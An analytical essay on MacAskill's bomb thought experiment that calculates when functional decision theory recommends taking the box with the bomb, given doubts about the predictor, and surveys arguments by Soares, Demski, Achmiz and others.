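A Left-taker can find a bomb in two ways. Either the setup is true and the predictor makes a mistake, which has probability (1 − h)ε, or the setup is broken and there is a bomb in Left regardless, which has probability hb. The agent burns in both cases, so its expected loss is

[(1 − h)ε + hb] × D.

A Right-taker finds a bomb if the setup is true and the predictor is right, or if the setup is broken and there is a bomb anyway. It pays the fee in both cases, so its expected loss is

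[(1 − h)(1 − ε) + hb] × C.

When ε is small enough to ignore, Left is better if

hbD < (1 − h + hb)C,

which for small h is roughly h < C/(bD). With D at $1 million, C at $100 and b at ½, the verdict flips when h is about 1 in 5,000. A Left-taker then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning, which costs it $100 on average, the same as the fee.

The stated error rate now hardly matters. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a trillion trillion, an agent who takes Left would lose an extra tenth of a cent on average. The table keeps b at ½.

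| Loss from burning (D) | Chance of a broken setup at which the verdict flips | Left-taker's expected loss if that chance is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 1 in 5,000 | $0.50 |
| $10 million | about 1 in 50,000 | $5 |
| $14.2 million (official US figure) | about 1 in 71,000 | $7.10 |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 5 million | $500 |
| $10 trillion | about 1 in 50 billion | $5 million |

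Heighn's claim that Left is still better for someone who values their life at $10 trillion holds only if the agent has almost no doubt about the setup. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the setup is false, such a person should pay the $100.

The threshold also depends on b, the chance that a broken setup has a bomb in Left. If every broken setup has one there, as a sadist might arrange, then with D at $1 million the agent should take Left only if the chance that the setup is broken is below 1 in 10,000. If only one broken setup in 1,000 has a bomb in Left, the agent can still take Left when the chance that the setup is broken is nearly 1 in 11.

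Soares's analysis in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* has the same form. Soares assumed that the predictor is stumped and guesses at random with probability two in a trillion trillion, and is otherwise accurate. A random guess is a broken setup with b = ½, so Soares in effect set h = 2 × 10⁻²⁴ and ε = 0. Soares also invited readers to assume that the predictor is stumped more often. With D at $1 million, the answer changes only when that probability exceeds about 1 in 5,000.

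### A doubt of one in a million

Suppose h is one in a million and D is $1 million. A Left-taker loses about $0.50 on average, and a Right-taker loses almost exactly $100. An FDT agent that chooses by its prior therefore takes Left.

This agent finds a bomb about one time in two million. When it does, the posterior odds for a Left-taker are about 500 quadrillion to one that the setup is broken. The agent is then practically certain that the bomb would have been there whatever its policy, and that Left will kill it. It could live by paying $100. An updateless agent takes Left anyway, because it compares the $0.50 with the $100, both calculated from its prior. Those figures would change if it had doubted the setup more beforehand, but doubts that arise after it sees the bomb don't affect them.

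This is harder to accept than MacAskill's original verdict. If the setup is true, an agent that finds a bomb has at least been unlucky, because its policy made meeting one very unlikely, whereas in a broken setup the policy never reduced that chance. Schwarz had already complained that FDT treats what an agent can see in a box as irrelevant, and here an FDT agent also disregards what it has inferred from what it sees.

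Demski explained in the thread under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that when FDT compares strategies, it gives the outcome MacAskill describes a weight of only one in a trillion trillion. Once the agent allows for a broken setup, that weight rises to one in two million, about 500 quadrillion times as much. With D at $1 million, the higher weight is still too small to change the policy.

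In the same thread, Vaniver defended policies of this kind with a bet on a fair coin. If the agent loses, it owes a good predictor $1. If it wins, she pays it $2, but only if she predicts that it would have paid after losing. An agent that has just lost gains nothing by paying, but a policy of paying earns $0.50 per bet on average, while a policy of refusing earns nothing. An agent that finds a bomb is like the loser of this bet, and the setup being true corresponds to winning the toss.

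The comparison is fair, but the coin could have landed the other way, whereas a broken setup was broken all along and the agent didn't know it. UDT treats both kinds of uncertainty alike. Someone who would pay after losing the toss might still refuse to burn for the sake of a possibility that only reflected their own lack of knowledge.

Two commenters under MacAskill's post discussed what a selfish person would want before opening their eyes. One thought such a person would choose to bind themselves to take Left. The other replied that a person who hasn't made a binding commitment can rationally take Right once they see the bomb. Both points still hold if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the setup is false. The commitment still looks like a good deal at $0.50, but if the person ever sees the bomb and has to take Left, the commitment will almost certainly have gained them nothing.

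Soares compared the agent to someone who has to make one move without knowing which of three games they are playing. The moves low, middle and high pay $5, $4 and $0 in the first game, $0, $4 and $5 in the second, and $5, $4 and $5 in the third. If the games are equally likely, middle is the best move, with an average of $4 against $3.33 for either of the others, although it isn't the best move in any of the games. Soares saw no more reason to call taking the bomb a mistake than to call playing middle a mistake.

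Achmiz objected that the agent isn't in this position, because "you can choose your action knowing which game you're playing". But the simulated agent in a true setup also sees a bomb, so an agent can't respond to a bomb by taking Right only in broken setups. This holds even for a Left-taker who is almost sure that the setup is broken, for whom the objection looks especially strong.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

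Several people in these threads would take Right because they don't believe the story about the predictor. They include the commenter who wouldn't believe in an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ whatever the evidence, and the one who thought the agent was probably misinformed.

For an agent who decides by prior probabilities, doubting the stated error rate isn't enough to justify taking Right. If D is $1 million, someone who thinks the predictor errs once in a million times should still take Left. Taking Right would make sense only if they thought there was more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance that the setup is broken.

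That is a very modest doubt. Here h is the chance that the story is false, given that someone tells it. In principle a UDT agent goes back to the probabilities it held before anyone told it about a predictor, but the possibilities in which nobody tells it such a story add the same amount to the expected value of both policies, so they cancel out. Few people who woke up beside a bomb and a note about a dead predictor would put h below 1 in 5,000. If the story is as likely to be false as true, a Left-taker loses $250,000 on average and a Right-taker loses $75. An FDT agent with ordinary human scepticism would therefore pay to take Right, as the commenters recommend.

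The commenter who rejected the error rate hoped only for "a slightly better chance of surviving" by taking Right, since both boxes might hold bombs. If both boxes would kill the agent, its choice makes no difference. With D at $1 million, the fee is worth paying after the agent sees the bomb if Right raises its chance of survival by more than 1 in 10,000.

### Updating first and applying FDT afterwards

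One compromise is for the agent to update on whether the setup is true before applying FDT. It would reason that it takes Left in true setups, so it would almost never find a bomb in one. It would then conclude from finding a bomb that the setup must be false, and that it should take Right because the bomb in a false setup doesn't depend on its choice. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* similarly asked why an FDT advocate couldn't take Left unless there was evidence of a bomb.

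Suppose the setup is true. The simulated agent sees a bomb, concludes that the setup is false and takes Right, so the predictor plants a bomb. The real agent finds it, wrongly draws the same conclusion and pays $100 to take Right.

The mistake is in the first step. An agent that takes Right whenever it sees a bomb is a Right-taker, whatever it believes about itself, and Right-takers find a bomb in nearly every true setup. If h is one in a million, this agent finds about two million bombs in true setups for every one it finds in a broken setup. Each time, it concludes that the setup is broken, and it is nearly always wrong.

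An agent that notices the mistake can't easily settle on an answer. If it is going to take Right, it has no reason to doubt the setup, so under FDT it should take Left. But if it is going to take Left, it should be almost certain that the setup is broken, and then it should take Right.

Choosing at random makes things worse. Suppose the agent takes Left 99% of the time when it sees a bomb, and the simulation's random choice is independent of the real agent's. The simulation takes Right 1% of the time, and the predictor then plants a bomb. In 99% of those cases, the real agent takes Left and burns. Its average loss is about $9,900, far more than if it always took Left or always took Right, because no predictor can forecast a random choice with an error rate of 10⁻²⁴.

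Heighn remarks that anyone who meets the bomb will take Right, but an agent that uses this as a rule runs into a related problem. On seeing the bomb, the agent would infer that its simulation took Right, and would then take Right itself. In a true setup, the simulation follows the same rule, so the predictor plants a bomb. The agent's inference is then correct, unlike the inference that the setup is broken, but the agent still pays $100 in nearly every true setup.

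Achmiz's policy of following FDT except when there is a bomb in Left amounts to the same thing. If h is one in a million, this policy costs about $99.50 more on average than always taking Left.

Whether the cost counts against the compromise depends on how one judges choices. To a critic of FDT, $100 is a fair price for not taking a box with a bomb in it. A defender who compares policies will think $100 is too much to pay to avoid a one in two million chance of burning, unless D is more than about $200 million.

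The compromise's reasoning seems a worse problem than the $100. CDT and EDT agents take Right because there is a bomb in Left, and they don't have to believe anything false about the predictor. An agent following the compromise also takes Right, but because of a belief that is almost always mistaken. An agent that wants to take Right would do better to drop that belief and accept that it is a Right-taker.

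*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* doesn't specify whether its agent should estimate the probability of a real match with the predictor before or after it sees the bomb. With a one in a million doubt, estimating beforehand favours Left, while estimating afterwards leads back to the compromise and its circular reasoning. The post describes burning as a harm the agent accepts in order to follow a good policy, which suggests estimating beforehand.

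### When would an agent that updates fully take Left?

An agent that updates on everything it has seen asks only what will happen if it takes Left now. Let g be the probability that the bomb is harmless, perhaps because it is a dud, a fake or a hallucination. Left then has an expected loss of (1 − g)D and Right costs C, so Left is better only if

g > 1 − C/D.

The bomb has to be more than 99.99% likely to be harmless if D is $1 million, and more than about 99.9993% likely if D is the official $14.2 million. Doubts about the predictor matter only through their effect on g.

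A real Left-taker is normally far from this threshold. If, as before, the chance of a broken setup is one in a million and the chance of a false sighting is one in a billion, the bomb is only about 0.2% likely to be harmless, so the agent should pay.

Removing every doubt about the predictor has an odd effect on an EDT agent whose eyesight is slightly unreliable. Taking Left would now be overwhelming evidence that the bomb is imaginary, at odds of about 10¹⁵ to one, so the agent takes Left. It goes back to taking Right once h is above about two in ten trillion. Its doubt about the predictor is what stops it from explaining the bomb away. (A CDT agent doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the box, so it relies on whatever it already believes about the bomb.)

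The bomb is also harmless if the agent is inside the predictor's simulation. Taking Left there hurts nobody and saves the real agent $100. In reality, taking Left costs D − C more than taking Right. An agent that cares equally about its real counterpart should therefore take Left if

P(simulation) × C > P(real) × (D − C),

which again requires a probability above 99.99% when D is $1 million.

A Left-taker can reach that figure. If it counts simulated and real sightings equally, and h is one in a million, it should be about 99.99995% sure that it is the simulation. It can therefore update on everything it sees and still take Left. Its choice flips when h is about 1 in 5,000, as a UDT agent's does, because both weigh saving C in a true setup against burning in a broken one. An agent that expects to take Right has only about an even chance of being the simulation, so it pays.

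Defenders of FDT can therefore reply that an agent that takes Left while certain it will die should instead think it is probably a simulation. But a commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* described an agent for which this reply doesn't work, one that is selfish in the sense of caring only about the person it is now. This agent takes Right however likely it is to be the simulation. Left burns it if it is real, and if it is the simulation, nothing it does matters to it, because the simulation ends when it chooses. The commenter explained that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter thought that humans plausibly do have such values.

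The reply also requires the simulation to have an experience like the agent's. With h at one in a million, the agent should take Right if it gives this less than about a 1 in 200 chance. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows it is real. A commenter there answered that if the agent can notice this difference and acts on it, the simulation is a poor guide to what the agent will do. That is true, but it doesn't help if the agent notices the difference and would take Left anyway, because such an agent is still predictable and knows that the bomb can kill it.

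### Looking for evidence of a malfunction

Soares would take the bomb, but advised anyone who faced one in real life to "spare no expense" in looking for evidence that the predictor has malfunctioned, and to take Right if she has. Seeing the bomb can't serve as this evidence, because the simulated agent sees one too. Useful evidence would be something missing from a true setup, such as a log showing that the simulation crashed, or a crate of identical notes that all have Right as the prediction.

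An agent that takes Left unless it finds such a clue avoids the compromise's circularity. If the setup is true, the simulated agent searches, finds no clue and takes Left, so the predictor plants no bomb. If it is false, the real agent has a good chance of finding this out and paying to take Right.

Suppose a search exposes 99% of the broken setups that contain a bomb and never raises a false alarm. With D at $1 million and h at one in a million, the search cuts the agent's average loss from $0.50 to about half a cent. Searching and then taking Left if nothing turns up is better than always paying as long as h is below about 1 in 50, compared with 1 in 5,000 for taking Left without a search.

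It also makes sense to spare no expense on the search. An agent that searches whenever it finds a bomb will almost never find a real one if the setup is true, so it will rarely have to pay for a search. If it does find one, the setup is almost certainly false, and a search that cuts the agent's risk of burning to 1% is worth about $990,000.

False alarms are dangerous, though. Suppose that when the setup is true, a search wrongly suggests a malfunction once in 1,000 times. When this happens in the simulation, the simulated agent takes Right and the predictor plants a bomb. If the real agent always finds the same misleading clue, it pays the fee, and the average cost is only about ten cents. But if false alarms in the simulation and in reality are independent, the real agent usually finds nothing, takes Left and burns. Its average loss is about $1,000, ten times the cost of always paying.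 So the search helps only if false alarms are very rare or the simulation reproduces them.

An agent that could tell whether it was in the simulation would do better still. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers such an agent in Newcomb's problem, where its best policy is to take one box if simulated and both if real. Here, the agent would take Left in the simulation and Right in reality. The predictor would then leave Left empty, and the agent would pay to avoid any bomb that a broken setup put there. But the predictor would be wrong about this agent, because she would forecast that it would take Left even with a real bomb there, and it wouldn't. An agent that believes her error rate applies to its own response to a real bomb can't also believe that it could fool her this way.

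A search that finds nothing does little to reassure a Left-taker that is sure it is real. If the search misses 1% of broken setups, the odds that the setup is broken fall from 5 × 10¹⁷ to one to 5 × 10¹⁵ to one. Soares accepted that in such a case the agent should take the bomb, knowing that it will die. With h at one in a million, the agent would die this way in about one in 200 million runs, compared with one in two million without the search.

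## Can the doubts be stipulated away, or removed by using ordinary numbers?

A thought experiment doesn't have to be realistic, so MacAskill can declare that the agent knows the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, even if nobody could have good evidence for it. A critic of FDT can instead change the numbers until they are easy to believe. Either move would stop an FDT agent from avoiding the case by doubting it.

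### Certainty and near-certainty

MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs applies only to an agent with no uncertainty about its situation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he anticipates the objection that a good Bayesian never assigns probability 1 to a claim about the world. He replies that this depends on what counts as evidence, because an agent assigns probability 1 to its evidence. He adds that very similar principles could require only near-certainty.

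The agent can see the bomb, so it is natural to treat it as evidence. The agent has only someone's word for the error rate, but the rate may still be stipulated in a thought experiment. This is consistent, because events with a probability of 10⁻²⁴ can happen. A Left-taker can be certain of both the setup and the bomb, and therefore certain that the predictor has made a mistake.

MacAskill needs certainty about the predictor to make FDT recommend Left, because an FDT agent with ordinary human doubts about the setup would pay the $100. Guaranteed Payoffs requires certainty about the bomb instead, and it rules out Left whatever is true of the predictor. Even if she is a fraud or never existed, taking Left kills the agent and taking Right costs $100.

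The near-certainty version of the principle has to weigh the remaining doubt by what is at stake. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that their house won't burn down this year. If it doesn't, insurance is a waste of money, but paying $100 to cover a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million is a bargain. They would wrongly turn it down if they acted on whatever was nearly certain. A workable version would be that the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility given everything it now believes. That still favours Right, but it is no longer a truism about cases without uncertainty. It is close to the rule that CDT and EDT agents already follow and that FDT agents reject.

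A Left-taker that is only nearly certain of the setup will stop believing in it when the bomb appears, so MacAskill has to stipulate full certainty.

Demski pointed out in the thread that full certainty would include certainty about which box the agent will take. Setting that aside, Demski said that a version of FDT could accept the principle for agents who have no uncertainty in their prior. The principle would then not cover the bomb case, because the predictor's failure rate is a prior uncertainty. If that uncertainty were removed by making her infallible, a Left-taker could never face a bomb.

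### How would anyone get into this situation?

Demski's more basic complaint was that MacAskill starts describing the problem only after the agent has seen the bomb. Demski thinks nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way to "predictably put agents into that scenario", which Demski calls the construction. The construction supplies the probabilities, and Demski judges policies by how well agents do on average when they go through it.

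To construct the bomb case, someone might pick an agent, simulate it looking at a bomb, and record which box it takes, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of recording the wrong one. They would then put a bomb in the real Left box or leave it empty, according to the record, and bring in the agent. If the agent is a Left-taker, this almost never produces the scene that MacAskill describes. At one run a second, it would take about 32 quadrillion years on average to put one Left-taker in front of a bomb.

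An experimenter who didn't want to wait could confront a Left-taker with a bomb at once by planting one regardless of what the simulation did. But that would break the setup, and an FDT agent who knew about it would take Right. The same is true of any method that regularly confronts Left-takers with bombs, because the bomb's presence then can't depend much on what they would do.

With an infallible predictor, the construction can't put a Left-taker in front of a bomb. Demski thinks it can be good for a construction to fail in this way, because the theory has then made a bad situation impossible. He refers to *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a dialogue between Soares and a correspondent published by MIRI, the research organisation where Soares and Yudkowsky worked. Another commenter under MacAskill's post extended the idea to fallible predictors, saying that good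 decisions then make bad outcomes unlikely.

Soares's correspondent agreed that problems of this kind need more detail, but guessed that game theorists would then get the right answer by their usual methods. Demski similarly describes the bomb case in terms of a game tree that includes every chance event and choice. FDT recommends the strategy with the best average result over the whole tree. CDT recommends a strategy that is also best from each later point, including the point at which the agent sees a bomb.

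Demski's demand is reasonable and exposes gaps in MacAskill's description, such as what the simulated agent saw, but it doesn't disqualify the case. As long as the failure rate is above zero, the construction will sometimes put an agent who takes Left in front of a bomb, and MacAskill can ask what that agent should do then. The construction determines how often this happens, but not whether a choice made in one run should be judged by the average over all runs.

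If theories are judged by constructed cases, we also need to know which cases count. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagines a predictor who gives $1 million to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to people who would take one. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) answers that problems which directly reward a theory don't count for or against any theory, because if one being pays only CDT agents, another could pay only FDT agents. In the bomb case, what happens to an agent depends on how it would act in the problem itself, whatever theory it uses, so this objection doesn't apply. Heighn, who defends FDT, agrees that the case is fair.

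### The gambler who can still walk away

Demski's gambler, who took a bet at excellent odds and lost, shows that a good policy can have a bad result. A commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* made the same point with a $100 lottery ticket that has a one in a trillion trillion chance of winning $1 million. Unknown to the buyer, this ticket will win, so buying it turns out well, but nobody would conclude that people should buy such tickets. Another reader objected that the agent in the bomb case can see the bomb, and that someone who knew the ticket would win should certainly buy it.

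The objection is right about what the agent knows. As Achmiz argued in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a gambler learns the result after betting, while the agent sees the bomb and still has both options. A defender of FDT can reply that nobody will bet with a gambler who is known to walk away after losing. In the bomb case, the predictor checks in advance whether the agent would walk away.

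A participant in that thread tested Achmiz's position with a hypothetical loan. A borrower needs $1,000 now and will repay $1,100 in a year, but the lender, Bob, doesn't trust the police or the courts. In one version, the borrower agrees to an implant that will kill them if they don't repay. In another, Bob's psychologists can tell very reliably what the borrower would do in any situation. There is a tiny chance that the borrower will need the $1,100 to save their life, and Bob lends only to people who would repay him even then.

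The participant thought it was an advantage to be someone who could get the second loan. Achmiz disagreed, because "pay up or die" is different from "pay up and die". The participant answered, correctly, that the borrower dies in both versions if the unlikely emergency happens. The two loans are therefore equally good deals at the outset. But the borrower with the implant has no way to survive the emergency, while the other borrower could survive by keeping the money and chooses not to. Achmiz finds this choice irrational, however good the odds were when the borrower took the loan.

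### Does taking Left refute the story?

Soares argued that an agent who takes Left shows that MacAskill's story is almost entirely false. Soares didn't defend Left as a good bet that had gone wrong.

The argument starts from the three games described earlier, in which middle is the best move for a player who doesn't know which game they are playing. Soares considers it foul play to call that player a fool afterwards for not choosing low, which would have won more in the game that came up.

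Soares then treats the bomb case as a mixture of two games. If the predictor is stumped and guesses, Soares agrees that Right is the best choice. If she is accurate and the agent takes Left, she forecasts Left and plants no bomb. So it can't all be true that she was accurate, that she planted a bomb because she expected Right, and that the agent takes Left. The agent controls whether it takes Left, and by doing so it ensures that the other two claims can't both be true.

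Soares compares this to being told, "assume you're going to take the $5 bill", and then having to choose between $5 and $10, with a $100 fine for violating the laws of logic. Soares would reject the assumption. Soares also does not accept that the agent would burn if it took a bomb left by an accurate predictor, because anything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent would get a puppy.

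MacAskill's predictor is fallible, but Soares doesn't think this rescues the story. If the agent has a 99% chance of being in a game where it can refute the story, it can call the story 99% wrong. At MacAskill's error rate, the story is wrong in all but about one case in a trillion trillion.

Achmiz replied that nobody had called the predictor perfect. If the agent sees a bomb and takes Left, the predictor has made a mistake, which the stated failure rate allows. Assuming that the prediction was accurate and then deriving a contradiction shows only that it was inaccurate.

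Achmiz is right that the story is consistent. If the predictor guesses wrong and an agent faces a real bomb, the agent can take Left and burn without contradicting anything in the story.

The agent cannot tell which game it is playing from seeing the bomb, because the simulated agent sees one too. Achmiz's objection that the agent does know would hold if a card on the table named the game. Soares would take Right if he were told that "the predictor is on the fritz, and you see the bomb".

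This limits what MacAskill can stipulate. If he tells the agent separately that the predictor guessed, FDT recommends Right and he loses his counterexample. If he mentions only the bomb and the failure rate, FDT recommends Left, and a Left-taker has to infer the mistake from the bomb. On MacAskill's view, how the agent learns of the mistake shouldn't matter, since Left is fatal either way. It matters to an FDT agent because a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb changes what an accurate predictor does, while a policy of taking Right on reading a true report of a malfunction doesn't.

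The dispute therefore depends on what a decision theory is supposed to assess. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that the two camps are answering different questions. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the disagreement to different ideas of what the project of decision theory is. MacAskill similarly writes that CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, while FDT seems to be a theory of the best procedure for making decisions.

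MacAskill proposes to assess both, using what he calls global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, this theory can imply that defecting is the right act, but that a person who expects to play repeatedly should be someone who cooperates. In the bomb case, it could imply that taking Right is the right act, and that it would have been better to become a Left-taker before the predictor ran her simulation. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* likewise distinguishes useful dispositions from rational acts.

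Demski thinks these distinctions don't affect the main argument for FDT. If CDT or EDT agents could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own, by their own standards, while FDT agents would keep FDT. This is a strong reason to prefer FDT when choosing a procedure in advance, but a weaker reason to take Left with the bomb already in view, because a critic can accept that a procedure is worth having and still reject one of the acts it leads to. The disagreement is still more than verbal, since the agent has to take one of the boxes and the two camps recommend different ones.

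### A $1,000 fine and a 5% error rate

Astronomical numbers and a horrible death make these problems harder to judge. The commenter who thought tiny chances of terrible outcomes mislead intuition proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and optionally raising the error rate. A participant in the 2021 thread had already written a similar version, in which an agent following FDT loses $1,000 when it could lose only $100.

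Suppose Left may contain a notice that whoever takes the box must pay $1,000. Right still costs $100. The predictor forecasts what each person would do on seeing the notice, and puts the notice in Left if she expects them to take Right. She is wrong about 5% of the people who would take Left on seeing it and 5% of those who would take Right. Anyone who finds Left empty takes it.

| | Number who find the fine | What each of them pays | Average over all 1,000 |
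|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Left-takers | 50 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 1,000 Right-takers | 950 | $100 | $95 |

FDT recommends Left here, and would at any error rate below 1 in 11. A defender will cite the last column, where Left-takers pay $45 less on average, while a critic will point out that among the people who find the fine, Left-takers pay ten times as much as Right-takers.

In this case, an agent that takes Left finds the fine once in 20 times, so finding it is no great surprise. If the agent began with a 1% doubt about the setup, and broken setups contain the fine half the time, finding the fine raises that doubt to only about 9%. The agent should still think that the predictor has probably made one of her ordinary mistakes. An FDT agent therefore can't use the fine as grounds for rejecting the story. For it to take Right because of doubts it had before finding the fine, those doubts would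 have to be above about 9%, compared with 1 in 5,000 when the loss was $1 million.

The evidence is easy to get, too. If the predictor had made 10 mistakes about 200 randomly chosen Left-takers, a tester could be 95% confident that her error rate for them was below 1 in 11. With a fee of $1 and a fine of $10, which have the same threshold, a psychology department could run the experiment with real money. The predictor wouldn't need to simulate anyone. A good judge of character might do well enough after an hour's conversation, so the agent would have little reason to suspect that it was a simulation. (For FDT to recommend Left, she would still have to judge people by their reasoning and not, say, by their nationality.)

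Knowingly paying $1,000 to avoid a $100 fee still looks wrong, though far less shocking than choosing to burn to death. Both choices violate Guaranteed Payoffs because the agent knows the outcome of taking each box and takes the worse one. In the money version, the agent pays an extra $900 and gets nothing for it.

Yet people do things like this and defend them. Many would understand a shopkeeper who spends $1,000 pursuing a customer over a $100 debt. But this comparison makes FDT look better than it should, because the shopkeeper has other customers who may hear about it, while the person paying the fine will never meet the predictor again. Removing the bomb removes a bias against FDT but may introduce one in its favour, since a reputation for stubbornness is often useful in everyday life.

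Achmiz objected to replacing the bomb with money, saying that a decision theory should also give sensible answers about life and death. That is a fair requirement, but the FDT agent uses the same formula in both cases. Someone who rejects Left even with the fine doesn't need the bomb to make their argument. Someone who accepts Left with the fine but rejects it with the bomb needs a reason beyond the greater harm, because FDT already requires a much lower error rate when the harm is greater.

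The predictors in other well-known problems would be far too unreliable for the bomb case. For instance, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) begins with Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. With a $100 fee and a predictor of that accuracy, an FDT agent would take Left only if the penalty were below $9,900.

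### A serious injury with a believable predictor

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a case that combines a serious injury with a believable error rate. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates an agent to guess whether it would painfully cut off its own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking up. His guesses are 99.9% accurate, and he wakes the agent only if he expects it to cut off the leg. Waking up is very good for the agent. According to the post, FDT implies that the agent should cut off its leg when the time comes, which the post calls crazy.

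Suppose waking up is worth ten times as much to the agent as its leg. An agent that would cut off its leg has a 99.9% chance of waking, so its policy is worth about nine legs on average. One that would refuse has a 0.1% chance, so its policy is worth a hundredth of a leg.

The predictor wakes nearly every agent that would cut off its leg, so nearly all of them face the choice, and defenders of FDT can't say that this situation hardly ever arises. Doubting the setup doesn't help much either. Such an agent expected to wake up, so being awake gives it no reason to think anyone has misled it. Before going to sleep, it should plan to refuse only if it thinks there is about a 90% chance that the story is false and it will wake up anyway.

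But the agent has received something in return, as Parfit's hitchhiker has. Achmiz would pay the driver because the hitchhiker has received their life for a far smaller price. By the same reasoning, Achmiz should perhaps cut off the leg. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* is more consistent and considers paying the driver irrational too, while accepting that the hitchhiker would have wanted to bind themselves to pay.

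So the leg case avoids unbelievable numbers. But the bomb case is so stark because the agent who burns gets nothing in exchange, and the leg case lacks that feature.

### The worse the outcome, the rarer it has to be

A critic can't easily design a case with a small fee, a terrible outcome and a believable error rate in which FDT still recommends Left. FDT recommends Left only if a Left-taker's total chance of finding the bomb, from a wrong prediction or a broken setup, is below about C/D. If the penalty is a $1,000 fine, FDT still recommends Left when Left-takers find it one time in 20. If the penalty is as bad as losing $1 million, they must find it less than about once in 10,000 times.

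Higher stakes also give an agent that takes Left more reason to doubt the setup once it finds the penalty. In every row of the table, the agent starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the setup is broken, and broken setups contain the penalty half the time. Each row's error rate is about half the highest rate at which FDT would recommend Left if the agent were certain of the setup.

| Penalty in Left | Error rate | A Left-taker's doubt about the setup after finding the penalty | What FDT recommends, given the initial doubt |
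|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1% | Left |
| $10,000 | 1 in 200 | 9% | Left |
| $100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | Almost a tie |
| $1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 91% | Right |
| $10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 99% | Right |

In the first two rows, an agent that takes Left and finds the penalty still believes the story, and FDT recommends accepting the penalty. In the last two rows, the agent would no longer believe the story, but FDT recommends paying the fee anyway. For FDT to recommend Left when the penalty is death, the agent's initial doubt must be far smaller than 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's stipulation of certainty meets this condition by setting the doubt to zero.

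To show how rarely a Left-taker would then burn, a commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagined that God tossed a coin at the beginning of the universe to decide whether all the bombs would be live or all would be duds, and that an agent has faced the bomb case every second since. The commenter asked whether anyone could tell from the results how the coin had landed. If the agent always takes Left, they almost certainly couldn't, because the chance that it would have found even one bomb by now is about 1 in 2.3 million.

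The post's author replied to a similar argument that a theory of rational action has to give the right answer in every case, however strange, just as a single wrong verdict about what someone ought to do would refute utilitarianism. On this view, the bomb's rarity is no defence of FDT, because it limits how often FDT agents burn but doesn't make it rational to take Left when the bomb is there. Someone who judges policies by their average results would still find the rarity a substantial defence, because it keeps a Left-taker's average loss below the $100 fee.
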